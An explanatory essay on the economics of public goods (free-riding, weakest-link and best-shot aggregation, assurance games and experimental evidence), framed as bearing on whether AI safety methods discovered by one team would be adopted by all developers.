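# Public goods that one actor can discover but all must adopt, and what they imply for AI safety

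## What is a public good, and how do separate efforts combine to supply one?

A single research team could find a method for making AI models safe, but the method might protect people only if every developer used it. Economists would call that a public good in two steps with different rules, because only one team has to discover the method, while any developer who refuses to use it can make adoption fail. Whether AI safety works this way depends on facts about developers and their methods.

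### Public goods and free-riding

A public good is a benefit that one person's use does not reduce and that nobody can withhold from anyone else. *What Are Global Public Goods?* (Chin, 2021) gives the example of public fireworks, which anyone close enough can watch. The economist Scott Barrett used star-gazing in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person watching a meteor shower does not reduce a neighbour's view of it, and when a town dims its lights, the view improves for everybody, including people who left their own lamps on.

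Few goods fit the definition perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a film in a cinema, where one viewer may spoil another's enjoyment, depending on where they sit and how much they mind company. Exclusion can also depend on rules. Barrett notes that a fishery open to all stops being open once somebody enforces a licence system. Likewise, secrecy or a patent can keep others from using a method, even though using it does not use it up, so a discovery becomes a public good only when its owner lets others have it.

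Suppose three shipowners share a harbour, and each can put 6 into a fund for a lighthouse. Every 6 in the fund buys light worth 4 to each owner. If all three pay, each gets light worth 12 and comes out 6 ahead. If one owner doesn't pay, the light is worth only 8 to each. That owner comes out 8 ahead, while the two who paid come out only 2 ahead. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding. Each owner is better off not paying, whatever the others do, because an owner who puts in 6 gets back only 4 from it.

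All three owners can do this sum, so nobody pays and the harbour stays dark. That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as it is here, where each owner gets 0 but could have had 6.

Governments deal with the problem within their own countries through taxes and the law, which is how they finance national defence. No institution has that power over countries. The United Nations cannot tax, as Barrett points out in his 2006 chapter, and a state can stay out of a treaty it dislikes. He also warns that supplying a public good leaves the world worse off if its costs exceed its benefits.

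### Sum, minimum and maximum

The lighthouse fund adds up what the owners put in, and the standard theory long assumed that all public goods worked this way. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer dropped that assumption and allowed other rules for how separate contributions produce the total supply. He called such a rule the social composition function, though the more common name now is aggregation technology. Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in their survey *Global Public Goods*, count this rule among the four properties that define a global public good, along with the two in the ordinary definition and the geographical range of the benefit. In their account, these properties affect how likely anyone is to supply the good and what kind of intervention would help.

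Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's best-known case, a low-lying island named Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. A rising sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so everybody's protection equals the smallest contribution. This is the weakest-link rule. The opposite rule, called best-shot, applies when several batteries fire at one missile heading for a city. A single hit saves the city and a second adds nothing, so supply equals the largest single contribution.

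With contributions x₁, x₂, …, x_N and total supply X, the three rules are:

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N
- Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, x_N)
- Best-shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, x_N)

The table shows the total under each rule when three actors contribute 2, 5 and 9, and the total after one of them adds one unit.

| Contributions | Sum | Weakest-link | Best-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 | 16 | 2 | 9 |
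| 3, 5, 9 | 17 | 3 | 9 |
| 2, 6, 9 | 17 | 2 | 9 |
| 2, 5, 10 | 17 | 2 | 10 |

Under the sum, it does not matter who adds the unit. Under each of the other two rules, only one actor's extra effort changes the total, and that actor is different for each rule. The middle contributor could double its effort to 10 and the weakest-link total would still be 2.

The same kind of object can follow different rules. Varian illustrates all three with city walls in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If the strength of a single wall depends on everyone's combined work, protection depends on the sum of their efforts. If the wall's height varies and attackers come over the lowest point, protection depends on the minimum effort. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, protection depends on the maximum effort. He adds that many real systems mix these cases.

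Brooks goes further and argues that Hirshleifer's own island, Anarchia, fails as an example. He imagines it as a square with two owners, one holding the western half and the other the eastern. Each owner's coast is as long as two sides of the square. The western owner can dyke his coast and add a third side-length along the inner boundary, which keeps his land dry whatever his neighbour does. If the neighbour wants protection too, he needs to dyke only his own coast, since the inner dyke already covers his third side. Together they build five side-lengths, where a joint dyke would have needed four. On this account, cooperation saves the owners one side-length of dyke, but each could protect his land without it.

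This seems right about the island, but it does less damage to the rule. Brooks accepts that once the community builds a single dyke around the coast, an owner who raises only his own stretch gains nothing. For any supposed weakest-link good, we should check whether an actor can buy the protection alone, even at a higher price. If it can, the smallest contribution no longer limits what everybody gets.

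### The ground between the extremes

Most real goods probably sit somewhere between the pure rules. Richard Cornes suggested an extension of the standard model in 1993 that covers this ground, and Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, developed it with a constant-elasticity function. The name means that the ease with which one contribution can replace another follows a single fixed parameter. Leaving out the weights that allow some actors to count for more than others, the function is

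X = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + x_N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The function raises each contribution to the power ρ, adds the results, and raises the sum to the power 1/ρ. ρ can take any value except zero. At ρ = 1 the function is the plain sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, X approaches the smallest contribution, and as ρ rises towards plus infinity, X approaches the largest. For the contributions 2, 5 and 9, X is already 1.99 at ρ = −4 and 9.21 at ρ = 4.

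The exponent ρ determines whose extra effort matters most. One more unit from an actor raises the total in proportion to that actor's current contribution to the power ρ − 1. At ρ = 1 this power is zero, so an extra unit from any actor raises the total equally. At ρ = −1 the power is −2, so a little more effort from the actor at 2 raises the total about 20 times as much as the same effort from the actor at 9. At ρ = 2, extra effort from the actor at 9 raises it four and a half times as much as the same effort from the actor at 2. Goods with an exponent below 1 are called weaker-link goods, where low contributions matter most though the others still count, and goods with an exponent above 1 are called better-shot goods, where high contributions matter most.

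The exponent also changes how actors behave. Under the plain sum, when others give more, each actor is in effect richer and cuts its own contribution. Cornes and Hartley show that a negative exponent adds an opposing effect, because a higher total makes an actor's own contribution more productive and so encourages the actor to give more. If the exponent is low enough, this second effect outweighs the first.

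The number of equilibria depends on the kind of good. A weaker-link good has exactly one, under fairly ordinary assumptions about preferences. A pure weakest-link good has a range of equilibria in which everybody contributes the same amount, anywhere from nothing up to the level that the least keen actor would choose. With a common textbook form of preferences and a high enough exponent, a better-shot good has the same equilibria as a pure best-shot good (apart from borderline ties), and in each of them one actor supplies everything while the rest give nothing. So best-shot is a fairly safe simplification for goods that come close to it, while weakest-link is riskier because softening the rule slightly can change the prediction a good deal.

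### Barrett's three classes

Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applied these rules to problems between states, using his own names for them. A single best effort is a good that one country, or a small group, can supply. A weakest link depends on the states that contribute the least. An aggregate effort, his name for the sum, depends on what all states do together. Anomaly (2009), in a review also titled *Why Cooperate?*, gives examples. A missile system that diverts an asteroid is a single best effort, since one capable country can build it and everyone on Earth benefits. Eradicating polio is a weakest link, since it fails if the disease survives anywhere. Slowing climate change is an aggregate effort, which could succeed without Monaco and Montenegro because they emit too little to make much difference.

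Barrett's 2006 chapter also distinguishes goods that can be supplied in degrees from those that are supplied completely or not at all. Countries can cut emissions by a little or a lot, but eradication is what he calls binary. When each actor's contribution is also binary, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the maximum of the contributions is 1 if anyone contributes, and the minimum is 1 only if everyone does.

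Eradicating polio involves both rules in turn. Someone had to develop a vaccine, and one success was enough for the whole world. Eradication then needed every country to take part. This closely resembles a pure two-stage good, which requires a best-shot discovery first and weakest-link adoption second. But partial adoption is worth nothing in the pure case, while partial adoption of a polio vaccine is worth a great deal because the vaccine protects the person who takes it even if nobody else does.

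### Four symbols, and reasoning from the end

In the pure case, N producers must adopt the method, which costs R to discover. Each producer receives a benefit b if all N adopt. Each adopter bears an adoption cost c, which is whatever it gives up in money, speed or performance by using the method. A producer therefore gets b − c if everybody adopts, −c if it adopts but another producer refuses, and 0 if it refuses.

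Brooks reproduces a textbook game with these payoffs, for two players with b = 2 and c = 1. If both contribute, each gains 1. If only one contributes, that player loses 1 and the other gets nothing. Both contributing is an equilibrium, but so is neither contributing, so adoption can fail even when everyone wants it to succeed.

For the group as a whole, discovery followed by full adoption is worth N(b − c) − R. With five producers, a benefit of 10, an adoption cost of 4 and a discovery cost of 20, that comes to 5 × 6 − 20 = 10, so the project is worth doing. But each producer's net gain from adoption is only 6, far less than the discovery cost of 20, so some producer needs a reason to pay more than its share.

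Discovery comes before adoption, so we analyse them by reasoning backwards. We first work out what the actors would do at the last stage in every situation they might face, then what an actor at the stage before would choose if it foresaw this. Varian's treatment of walls illustrates the method. Suppose two neighbours share a wall that protects them only up to its lowest point. The first would pay for her half up to a height of 5 metres, and the second would pay for his up to 3. She builds first, and he sees the result. He will match any height up to 3 metres and go no further. If she builds 2 metres, they get a wall of 2, but if she builds 5, they get a wall of only 3 and her extra 2 metres are wasted. She can predict this, so she builds 3.

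If they had built at the same time, any equal height from 0 to 3 could have been an equilibrium. Taking turns leaves only the best of these. But when the supply is the sum of the efforts, Varian finds that taking turns never raises the total and sometimes lowers it, because whoever goes first can do nothing and leave the work to the other.

Adoption is the last stage of a two-stage good, so the analysis starts with N producers who already have the method and are each comparing b with c. It then turns to R. A sponsor has no reason to pay for the discovery, however cheap, if it expects producers to refuse the method. Even if it expects all of them to adopt, it may still hope that someone else will pay.

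## If one discoverer is enough, who pays for the discovery?

Suppose for now that everybody benefits as soon as somebody makes the discovery. Each of N actors values it at v, and any of them can make the discovery by paying R. Whoever pays ends up with v − R, everybody else gets v, and if nobody pays they all get 0. If full adoption were certain, v would be b − c, and doubt about adoption lowers v.

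The outcome depends on how R compares with v and with Nv, the total value to all the actors. If five actors each value the discovery at 6, Nv is 30.

- If R is at most 6, an actor gains by paying for the discovery even with no help. In equilibrium one actor pays, since a second payment would buy nothing, and each actor hopes that the payer will be somebody else.
- If R is between 6 and 30, the discovery is worth having, but it costs more than it is worth to any single actor. Nobody pays alone.
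- If R is above 30, the discovery costs more than it is worth to all five together, and they are better off without it.

The earlier example, with a discovery cost of 20, falls in the middle range. The five actors could still get the discovery by pooling their money. Suppose each promises to pay 4 on condition that the other four do the same. Each actor is then pivotal, meaning that its choice decides whether the good is supplied. Its net gain is 2 if it promises and 0 if it refuses, so all five promising is an equilibrium. Nobody promising is also an equilibrium, and the actors may well haggle over the shares.

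### When nobody knows who will pay

When a discovery is cheap enough that any actor would pay for it if no one else did, the actors still have to settle who pays. With five possible payers, there are five equilibria in which exactly one pays, and the game gives no basis for choosing among them. If the actors are alike and choose without seeing each other's choices, each has to guess whether someone else will pay.

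Game theorists often analyse such guessing through a mixed equilibrium, in which each actor pays with some probability and does equally well whether it pays or not. Osborne's *Introduction to game theory* illustrates the idea with witnesses to a crime, who each want somebody to call the police but would rather not make the call themselves.

Let q be the probability that any one actor does not pay. An actor that pays gets v − R for certain. An actor that doesn't pay gets v unless all the N − 1 others also stay out, which happens with probability q^(N−1). The two choices are equally good when

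v − R = v(1 − q^(N−1))

This gives q^(N−1) = R/v, so q = (R/v)^(1/(N−1)). The probability that all N actors stay out is q^N, or

(R/v)^(N/(N−1))

The table shows the results when the discovery costs half of what it is worth to each actor.

| Number of actors | Chance that a given actor pays | Nobody pays | Exactly one pays | Two or more pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
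| 5 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

So adding potential discoverers makes the discovery less likely. An actor is indifferent between paying and not paying only if the chance that none of the others pays equals R/v, which is 0.5 here, regardless of the group's size. The overall risk of failure is below 0.5 only because the actor might also pay, and the chance of that shrinks as the group grows.

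Two or more actors can also pay for the same discovery. This is wasteful, but in a sizable group it happens less often than failure and loses less. With five actors, a v of 6 and an R of 3, a duplicate payment wastes 3, while failure loses the 27 that the group would have gained. On average each actor gets 3, so the group gets 15.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for a small group of sponsors who know each other, because once one sponsor announced that it had started work, the others would no longer have to guess. The figures fit better where actors keep their research plans secret.

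### Waiting for somebody else

Sponsors can also put off paying to see whether someone else will, so the discovery may arrive late instead of never. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, treated the private supply of a public good as a waiting game. Anyone could slay the dragon, but everyone would prefer that somebody else did, so free-riding keeps the dragon alive longer.

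A simple version gives an idea of how large that cost can be. Keep the five actors with a v of 6 and an R of 3, and suppose that a benefit loses value at a rate of 10% for each year it is delayed. An actor that pays today gains 3. If it waits a year, it loses about 0.3 through the delay, but it saves the 3 if somebody else pays in the meantime. Waiting and paying are therefore equally good when the other four, taken together, pay at a rate of 10% a year. That comes to 2.5% for each actor and 12.5% for all five, so the average wait is 8 years. With only two actors, each pays at a rate of 10%, and the average wait is 5 years. In general, with a discount rate r, the average delay in this equilibrium is

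((N − 1)/N) × R/(r(v − R))

Since waiting is no better than paying at once, each actor expects a gain worth 3 today. As in the guessing game, the group ends up with 15 when it could have had 27. The actors lose through delay everything they hoped to save by letting others pay.

When costs differ and each actor knows only its own, waiting has one advantage over guessing, which is that the work tends to go to the actor who can do it most cheaply. An actor with a low cost gives up more by waiting and saves less by free-riding, so it stops waiting sooner.

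### Unequal actors

Differences in what the discovery is worth to each actor can help even more. Suppose the discovery again costs 20 and is worth 30 in total to five actors, but one values it at 22 and the other four at 2 each. The large actor pays 20 and comes out 2 ahead, and the rest free-ride. It has no reason to wait and see whether another actor will pay, because none of them ever would.

Varian studied actors with different benefits and costs who also choose how much effort to make, where more effort raises the chance of success. He found that under the best-shot rule, only the actor with the highest benefit relative to its cost makes any effort. That actor makes too little, because it counts only its own benefit. It can also be the wrong actor for the job, since it may have the highest ratio by caring a great deal about the result, even if its costs are not the lowest.

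Suppose, for example, that x units of effort leave a chance of failure of e^(−x), which is 37% after one unit and 14% after two. Actor A values success at 10 and pays 2 per unit of effort. Actor B values success at 40 and pays 4. An actor working alone does best to stop when the chance of failure equals its unit cost divided by its benefit, which is 20% for A and 10% for B. B's ratio is lower, so by Varian's result B does the work, at a cost of 9.2. The two would be better off in total if A did the work instead and continued until the chance of failure was 4%, which would cost only 6.4.

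Varian treats the best-shot case as equivalent to the sum, which seems hasty. Suppose A's effort has already cut the chance of failure to 20%. Under the sum, B would add a little more. Under best-shot, B cannot build on A's effort and would have to make all 2.3 units itself. That would leave B with 26.8, whereas accepting A's result gives it 32. So B free-rides, and A working alone is also an equilibrium. The actor with the most to gain is likely to make the effort, but may not if another actor is willing to do a passable job.

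The order of moves can decide which actor supplies the good. If A moves first and does nothing, B has to supply it, and the chance of failure is 10%. If B moves first, it can do nothing and leave the work to A, and the chance of failure is 20%. For the most reliable result, Varian advises having the actor with the lower benefit-cost ratio move first. Outside a formal game, an actor could perhaps get the advantage of moving first by closing its research team, because the others would then know that it would not supply the good.

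### When research can fail

In most of these examples R bought a certain success. Research projects often fail, and a second team is then no longer pure waste. If n teams work independently and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Each new team helps only if all the earlier ones fail, so the k-th team adds p(1 − p)^(k−1) to the chance of success. The table shows what that added chance is worth when p is 0.5 and five actors each value the discovery at 6.

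| Team | Added chance of success | Worth to all five actors | Worth to one actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 15 | 3 |
| Second | 0.25 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Third | 0.125 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| Fourth | 0.0625 | 1.88 | 0.38 |

If each team costs 2, the group does best with three teams and a success chance of 87.5%. But once one team is at work, a second would add only 1.5 to its sponsor's gains, so nobody pays for it and the chance of success stays at 50%. When research is uncertain, one sponsor may therefore not be enough.

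The case for calling discovery a best-shot good weakens as the problem gets harder. If each team independently has a 1% chance of success, a second team raises the overall chance by 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the first did. For the first few teams, the overall chance is then roughly the sum of their individual chances, and discovery becomes a better-shot good.

This depends on the teams failing for different reasons. Suppose they all try the same approach, which has a 62.5% chance of being workable, and each team has an 80% chance of success if it is. One team still has a 50% chance of success. A second team adds only 10 percentage points instead of 25, because it cannot help if the approach is unworkable. A sponsor who wants to add to what others are doing should therefore probably fund a different approach.

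### What people do in experiments

People in laboratory experiments often free-ride less than theory predicts. *Public Goods: A Survey of Experimental Research* (Ledyard, 1994) describes an experiment in which four students get $5 each and can put any part of it into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. Each student gets back only 50 cents for every dollar they put in, so theory predicts that no one will contribute. But groups can be expected to contribute 40% to 60% of their money.

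Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, offered one explanation, that the level of some public goods does not depend on the sum of contributions. They expected the least free-riding when the smallest contribution sets the level (weakest-link) and the most when the largest does (best-shot), and they ran experiments with both rules and with the sum. When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. When players made sealed bids at the same time, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal. We would expect this kind of gap under best-shot, because a player who sees the other's move knows whether anyone still needs to contribute.

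*Considerations of Fairness and Strategy* (Prasnikar and Roth, 1992) then used the best-shot game to test how far ideas of fairness change what people do. *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) describes the rules. The first player chose how many units to buy at $0.82 each, and the second saw this number before choosing. Both then received the benefit of whichever number was larger. The first unit was worth $1.00 to each player, the second $0.95, and each further unit 5 cents less. A player acting alone would buy four units, since the fourth was worth $0.85 and the fifth only $0.80.

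| Units bought by first and second player | First player earns | Second player earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | $3.70 | $0.42 |
| 1 and 0 | $0.18 | $1.00 |
| 4 and 0 | $0.42 | $3.70 |
| 4 and 4 | $0.42 | $0.42 |

Theory predicts that the first player buys nothing and the second buys four units. Buying even one unit is a mistake for the first player, because the second then does best to buy nothing. The predicted split is lopsided, and the total is too low, since the two players' combined earnings would be highest at 12 units.

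Each subject played ten rounds in the same role, against a new opponent each time. Some knew that both players had the same payoffs, while others knew only their own, as in Harrison and Hirshleifer's earlier best-shot game, which gave similar results. In both groups, players quickly learned not to both buy units in the same round, and by the tenth round the predicted outcome was the most common one. The group that knew both players' payoffs reached it faster, and before the last round every first player in that group had learned to buy nothing.

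People accepted such an unequal result, which is surprising because they refuse similar ones elsewhere. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In the experiments that Roth and Erev review, proposers in the United States and Slovenia still most often offered an even split after ten rounds, although theory predicts that they would keep nearly everything.

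Prasnikar and Roth explained the difference by what happens to a player who is more generous than theory predicts. In the ultimatum game, a better offer gives the other player more reason to accept, so generosity is profitable. In the best-shot game, a first player who buys some units gives the second a reason to buy none.

*What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, 2002) tested this explanation on 126 students from economics courses. Each student played one of three games for 14 rounds: a sum game with simultaneous moves, a sum game with moves in turn, or a best-shot game with moves in turn. The first player valued the good slightly more than the second. Alone, the first would have bought nine units and the second eight. When players moved in turn, theory predicted that the first would buy nothing and earn $1.14, while the second would buy eight units and earn $0.35.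 When they moved simultaneously, theory predicted that the first would buy all nine units.

In all three games, a contribution from the player predicted to free-ride gave the other player less reason to contribute. Prasnikar and Roth's account therefore implies that the prediction should have held in all three. Over the last five rounds, it held in 61% of the best-shot games, but in only 17% of the sum games where players moved in turn and 1% of those where they moved simultaneously.

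Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people resist an unequal result when another outcome would be more equal and leave the worse-off player with more. Such outcomes exist when contributions are added together, because two players who buy four units each end up with eight. Under best-shot they end up with only four, so half of the money is wasted. This seems the better explanation, and it suggests that people tolerate free-riding on a discovery partly because a second discovery would be pointless. But real sponsors, unlike these players, can split the bill for a single project.

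The best-shot results also show that the actor who wants the good more can end up free-riding, as in the example of A and B. But in both experiments, the players knew who would move first, and either player could afford to supply the good alone. The results are therefore of little help in predicting what happens when a discovery costs more than it is worth to any one actor.

Free-riding had more effect on who paid than on how much of the good the players got. Over the last five rounds, supply averaged 7.33 units under the best-shot rule. When supply was the sum of the players' contributions, it averaged 7.16 units if they moved simultaneously and 6.55 if they moved in turn. The two players' combined earnings would have been highest at 17 units.

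## If every producer must adopt, how many will?

Suppose somebody has made the discovery and given it away. With b = 10 and c = 3, each of the N producers gains 7 if everybody adopts. A producer that adopts loses 3 if any other refuses, and a producer that refuses gets 0.

Adopting gives a producer 7 if all the others adopt and −3 if even one refuses, while refusing gives it 0. Each producer therefore adopts if, and only if, it expects all the others to, which makes this an assurance game. "All adopt" and "none adopts" are both equilibria whenever b exceeds c for every producer. A mixture of adopters and refusers can't last, because one refusal leaves every adopter with a loss it could avoid by refusing too.

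Producers have little incentive to free-ride here. An owner who didn't pay for the lighthouse still benefited from its light, but a producer that refuses the method when all the others have adopted it gets nothing instead of 7. Every producer's adoption is necessary, so none can leave the work to the rest. This also makes mistrust a strong deterrent to adopting, since every adopter loses 3 if any producer refuses.

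One reluctant producer is enough to remove the equilibrium in which all adopt. Suppose that adoption costs one of five producers 12 instead of 3. That producer would refuse even if it were certain that the others would adopt, because it would pay 12 for a benefit of 10. The other four can predict this, so they refuse too, and the only remaining equilibrium is that none adopts. Full adoption would give the four a combined net gain of 28 and the fifth a net loss of 2, so the four could afford to pay the fifth to adopt.

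### How much trust adoption takes

If P is the probability that all the others adopt, adopting pays when P × b is at least c, so P must be at least c/b. With b = 10 and c = 3, that is 0.3, which doesn't sound demanding. But P covers all the other producers together. If each of them adopts with probability p, independently of the rest, then P is p^(N−1), and each must be reliable with a probability of at least

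p = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The table shows this probability when b = 10.

| Adoption cost | 2 producers | 5 producers | 10 producers | 20 producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 56% | 77% | 89% |
| 3 | 30% | 74% | 87% | 94% |
| 6 | 60% | 88% | 94% | 97% |
| 9 | 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.4% |

With a cost of 3, a producer needs to think each of the others is about 74% reliable to adopt when there are five producers, and about 94% reliable when there are twenty. Cutting the cost helps only modestly in a large group. With twenty producers, a cut from 3 to 1 lowers the required reliability from 94% to 89%.

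The requirement is easier to meet if the producers' decisions are correlated. Suppose they all follow the same standards body, so that the others either all adopt or all refuse. A 30% chance that they adopt is then enough to justify adopting, whether there are two producers or twenty. A public event that every producer sees, and knows the others have seen, could therefore do more than separate assurances from each of them.

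Adopting in turn also helps, provided that everyone can see who has adopted and nobody can reverse it. If nineteen of twenty producers have adopted, the last gains 7 by joining them and doesn't need to trust anyone. The eleventh needs to be about 87% confident that each of the nine producers after it will adopt. The first still needs to trust all nineteen others, so one producer has to take the full risk.

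### Unequal costs and private costs

Producers can often adopt a method more or less thoroughly, and they may disagree about how far to go. Varian found that when the outcome depends on the lowest effort, the actor with the lowest benefit relative to its cost sets the level for everyone, which is the reverse of his best-shot result.

Actors A and B from the research example illustrate his result. Working alone, they would stop at a 20% and a 10% chance of failure, respectively. If only the smaller effort counts, B gains nothing by going further than A, so the best they can reach without an agreement is 20%. The best level for the two together is 12%, their combined unit cost of 6 divided by their combined benefit of 50.

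*The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) shows that, in general, the level of provision the least willing actor prefers is the highest that can be an equilibrium. The best level for the group lies between those preferred by the least and the most willing actors. If all actors are alike, they only need to coordinate on the best equilibrium. If they differ, even the best equilibrium is below the best level for the group, and the more willing actors would have to compensate the others for going further.

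They applied this to COVID-19 in the summer of 2020, before a vaccine was available. They argued that a country that relaxed its controls and let an outbreak grow put every other country at risk, so control of the virus depended on the country that did least to contain it. The pure rule probably overstates this dependence, because a country could restrict travel, which works rather like Brooks's inner dyke. But Caparrós and Finus doubt that travel restrictions would work for long in a connected world.

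Suppose each producer no longer knows the others' adoption costs, only its own, and that costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 11. There are five producers and b is still 10. A producer with a cost above 10 will refuse. The chance that the other four all have costs below 10 is 68%, so adopting is worthwhile only for a producer whose own cost is below 6.8. But the chance that the other four are all below 6.8 is only 15%, which lowers the limit to 1.5. Repeating this step lowers the limit to zero, so nobody adopts. Yet in 62% of cases all five costs are below 10, and everyone would have gained if all had adopted.

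This collapse depends on how the costs are spread. Suppose that each producer has a cost of 5 with a probability of 93% and a cost of 12 otherwise, which gives about the same average. A producer with a cost of 5 will adopt if there is at least a 50% chance that the others are all willing, and here the chance is 75%. All five can then adopt in 70% of cases. A group whose costs are moderate but uncertain may do worse than one in which nearly all producers are clearly willing and a few are clearly not.

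In *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, Barbieri and Malueg (2019) analysed private costs when actors can contribute any amount. They found that lowering even one actor's likely costs benefits everybody, because the others can then expect that actor to contribute more and will contribute more themselves. Making the actors more similar, however, can leave them worse off.

An example in Barbieri and Malueg's 2011 draft illustrates how much private information can reduce supply. When the supply is X, one more unit is worth 1 − X to each actor. Each actor's cost per unit lies between 0 and 1 and is usually close to 0. In the best equilibrium, the expected supply is 1 − N × (average cost), where N is the number of actors. If the average cost is 1/11, the expected supply is 0.82 with two actors but only 0.09 with ten.

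Actors can recover much of this loss by talking to each other first. If they could tell one another their exact costs, the expected supply would be 0.83 with two actors and 0.50 with ten. They would have no reason to lie, because only the highest reported cost affects the level. An actor with a lower cost cannot change the outcome by exaggerating its willingness, and the actor with the highest cost gets the level it likes best by telling the truth. But if actors can report only whether their costs are likely to be high or low, they do have a reason to lie. An actor that claims to be willing encourages the others to contribute more, so presumably every actor would make the claim.

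### When a refuser benefits from others' adoption

In the pure case, a producer that refuses gets nothing, so it cannot free-ride. But a country gains from its neighbours' vaccination programmes even if it runs none itself, so free-riding is possible with infectious diseases. In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett (2003) worked out when it occurs.

In his model, a disease dies out in a country once the vaccinated share of the population reaches 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. For polio R₀ is about 6, so the critical share is about 83%. Eradication requires every country to reach the critical share. A country that gets there alone has to keep vaccinating, because the disease can return from abroad, as smallpox returned to Botswana from South Africa. Once the last country has eliminated the disease, all countries can stop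 vaccinating.

Once every other country has eliminated the disease, the last one can either pay once to vaccinate the critical share of its population and then stop vaccinating for good, or live with the disease and pay every year for some infections and some vaccination. If a vaccination costs 12, including the risk of side effects, and the critical share is 83%, the one-off cost is about 10 per inhabitant. At a discount rate of 5%, paying it makes sense only if the disease would otherwise cost at least 0.50 per inhabitant each year.

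This figure falls as other countries eliminate the disease, because less infection arrives from abroad. Suppose the disease costs every country 0.80 per inhabitant each year while nobody has eliminated it, or 16 in all. Eradication at a cost of 10 would leave each country 6 better off. But if the yearly cost to the last country has fallen to 0.40, or 8 in all, that country will keep the disease because eliminating it would cost more.

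Barrett derives conditions for both possibilities. If the last country with the disease would itself gain from eliminating it, countries can face an assurance game, with one equilibrium in which every country merely controls the disease and another in which all eliminate it. If the last country would not gain, although all countries would be better off if they all eliminated the disease, the second equilibrium disappears. Elimination is even less attractive while other countries still have the disease, so each country does better by refusing whatever the others do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma like the lighthouse. Barrett concludes that coordination will sometimes be enough, but that some eradication programmes need an institution that can enforce an agreement.

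For any weakest-link good, the last producer's choice therefore depends on what it would lose by refusing. In the example with b = 10 and c = 3, suppose a lone refuser keeps 8 of the 10 because the others have adopted. Adopting would then add only 2 to its benefit and cost it 3, so it refuses. A competitive gain from refusing would have the same effect.

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, found a similar change in weaker-link goods. In their main example, two players can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. If both contribute 2, each gets a net payoff of 4. But the last unit adds little, so a player who cuts back to 1 while the other stays at 2 gets 4.5. In the only equilibria, one player contributes 1 unit and gets 1, while the other contributes nothing and gets 3. When Arce and Sandler made returns diminish more slowly, both players contributing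 2 became an equilibrium again.

They suggest that a leader could improve on this by deciding what each player hears. The leader picks at random among three plans, in which the first and second players contribute 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 2 and 2, and tells each player only their own contribution. A player told to contribute 1 knows that the other is contributing 2, and does best by complying. A player told to contribute 2 doesn't know whether the other is contributing 1 or 2, and can expect 3.25. On average each player gets 3.67, more than even the free-rider gets in the ordinary equilibria.

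The scheme is fragile, though, because a player told to contribute 2 expects the same payoff, 3.25, from contributing 2, 1 or nothing, and so gains nothing by complying. A leader's job is much easier in a pure assurance game. It can publicly announce that everyone should adopt, and nobody who believes the announcement has a reason to depart from it. Arce and Sandler link this role to that of a political entrepreneur, who coordinates other people's actions and keeps part of the gain. A producer or a standards body could perhaps fill it without the power to enforce adoption.

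### What groups do in experiments

According to the textbook discussion that Brooks reproduces, two players who face this choice make matching choices in every equilibrium, so it seems sensible for both to contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiment supported this optimistic view of weakest-link goods, at least when players moved one after the other. Larger groups whose members choose simultaneously have done much worse.

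The best-known evidence comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. In groups of 14 to 16, students each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own. After each round, they learned only the lowest effort.

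| Own effort | Earns if the lowest is 7 | Earns if the lowest is 4 | Earns if the lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Any of the seven effort levels is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7. But the students' first choices varied widely, and their efforts then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72% of them had reached the lowest effort, and it was the most common choice in every group that round.

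The experimenters then made effort free for the same groups. In the first round 84% chose 7, the highest effort, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the cost returned, 84% fell to the lowest effort within five rounds. A few rounds of high effort had not built enough trust to keep effort high, although the groups may never have seen every member choose 7 in the same round. If 4% of players hold back at random, a group of 15 has a 46% chance of including at least one of them.

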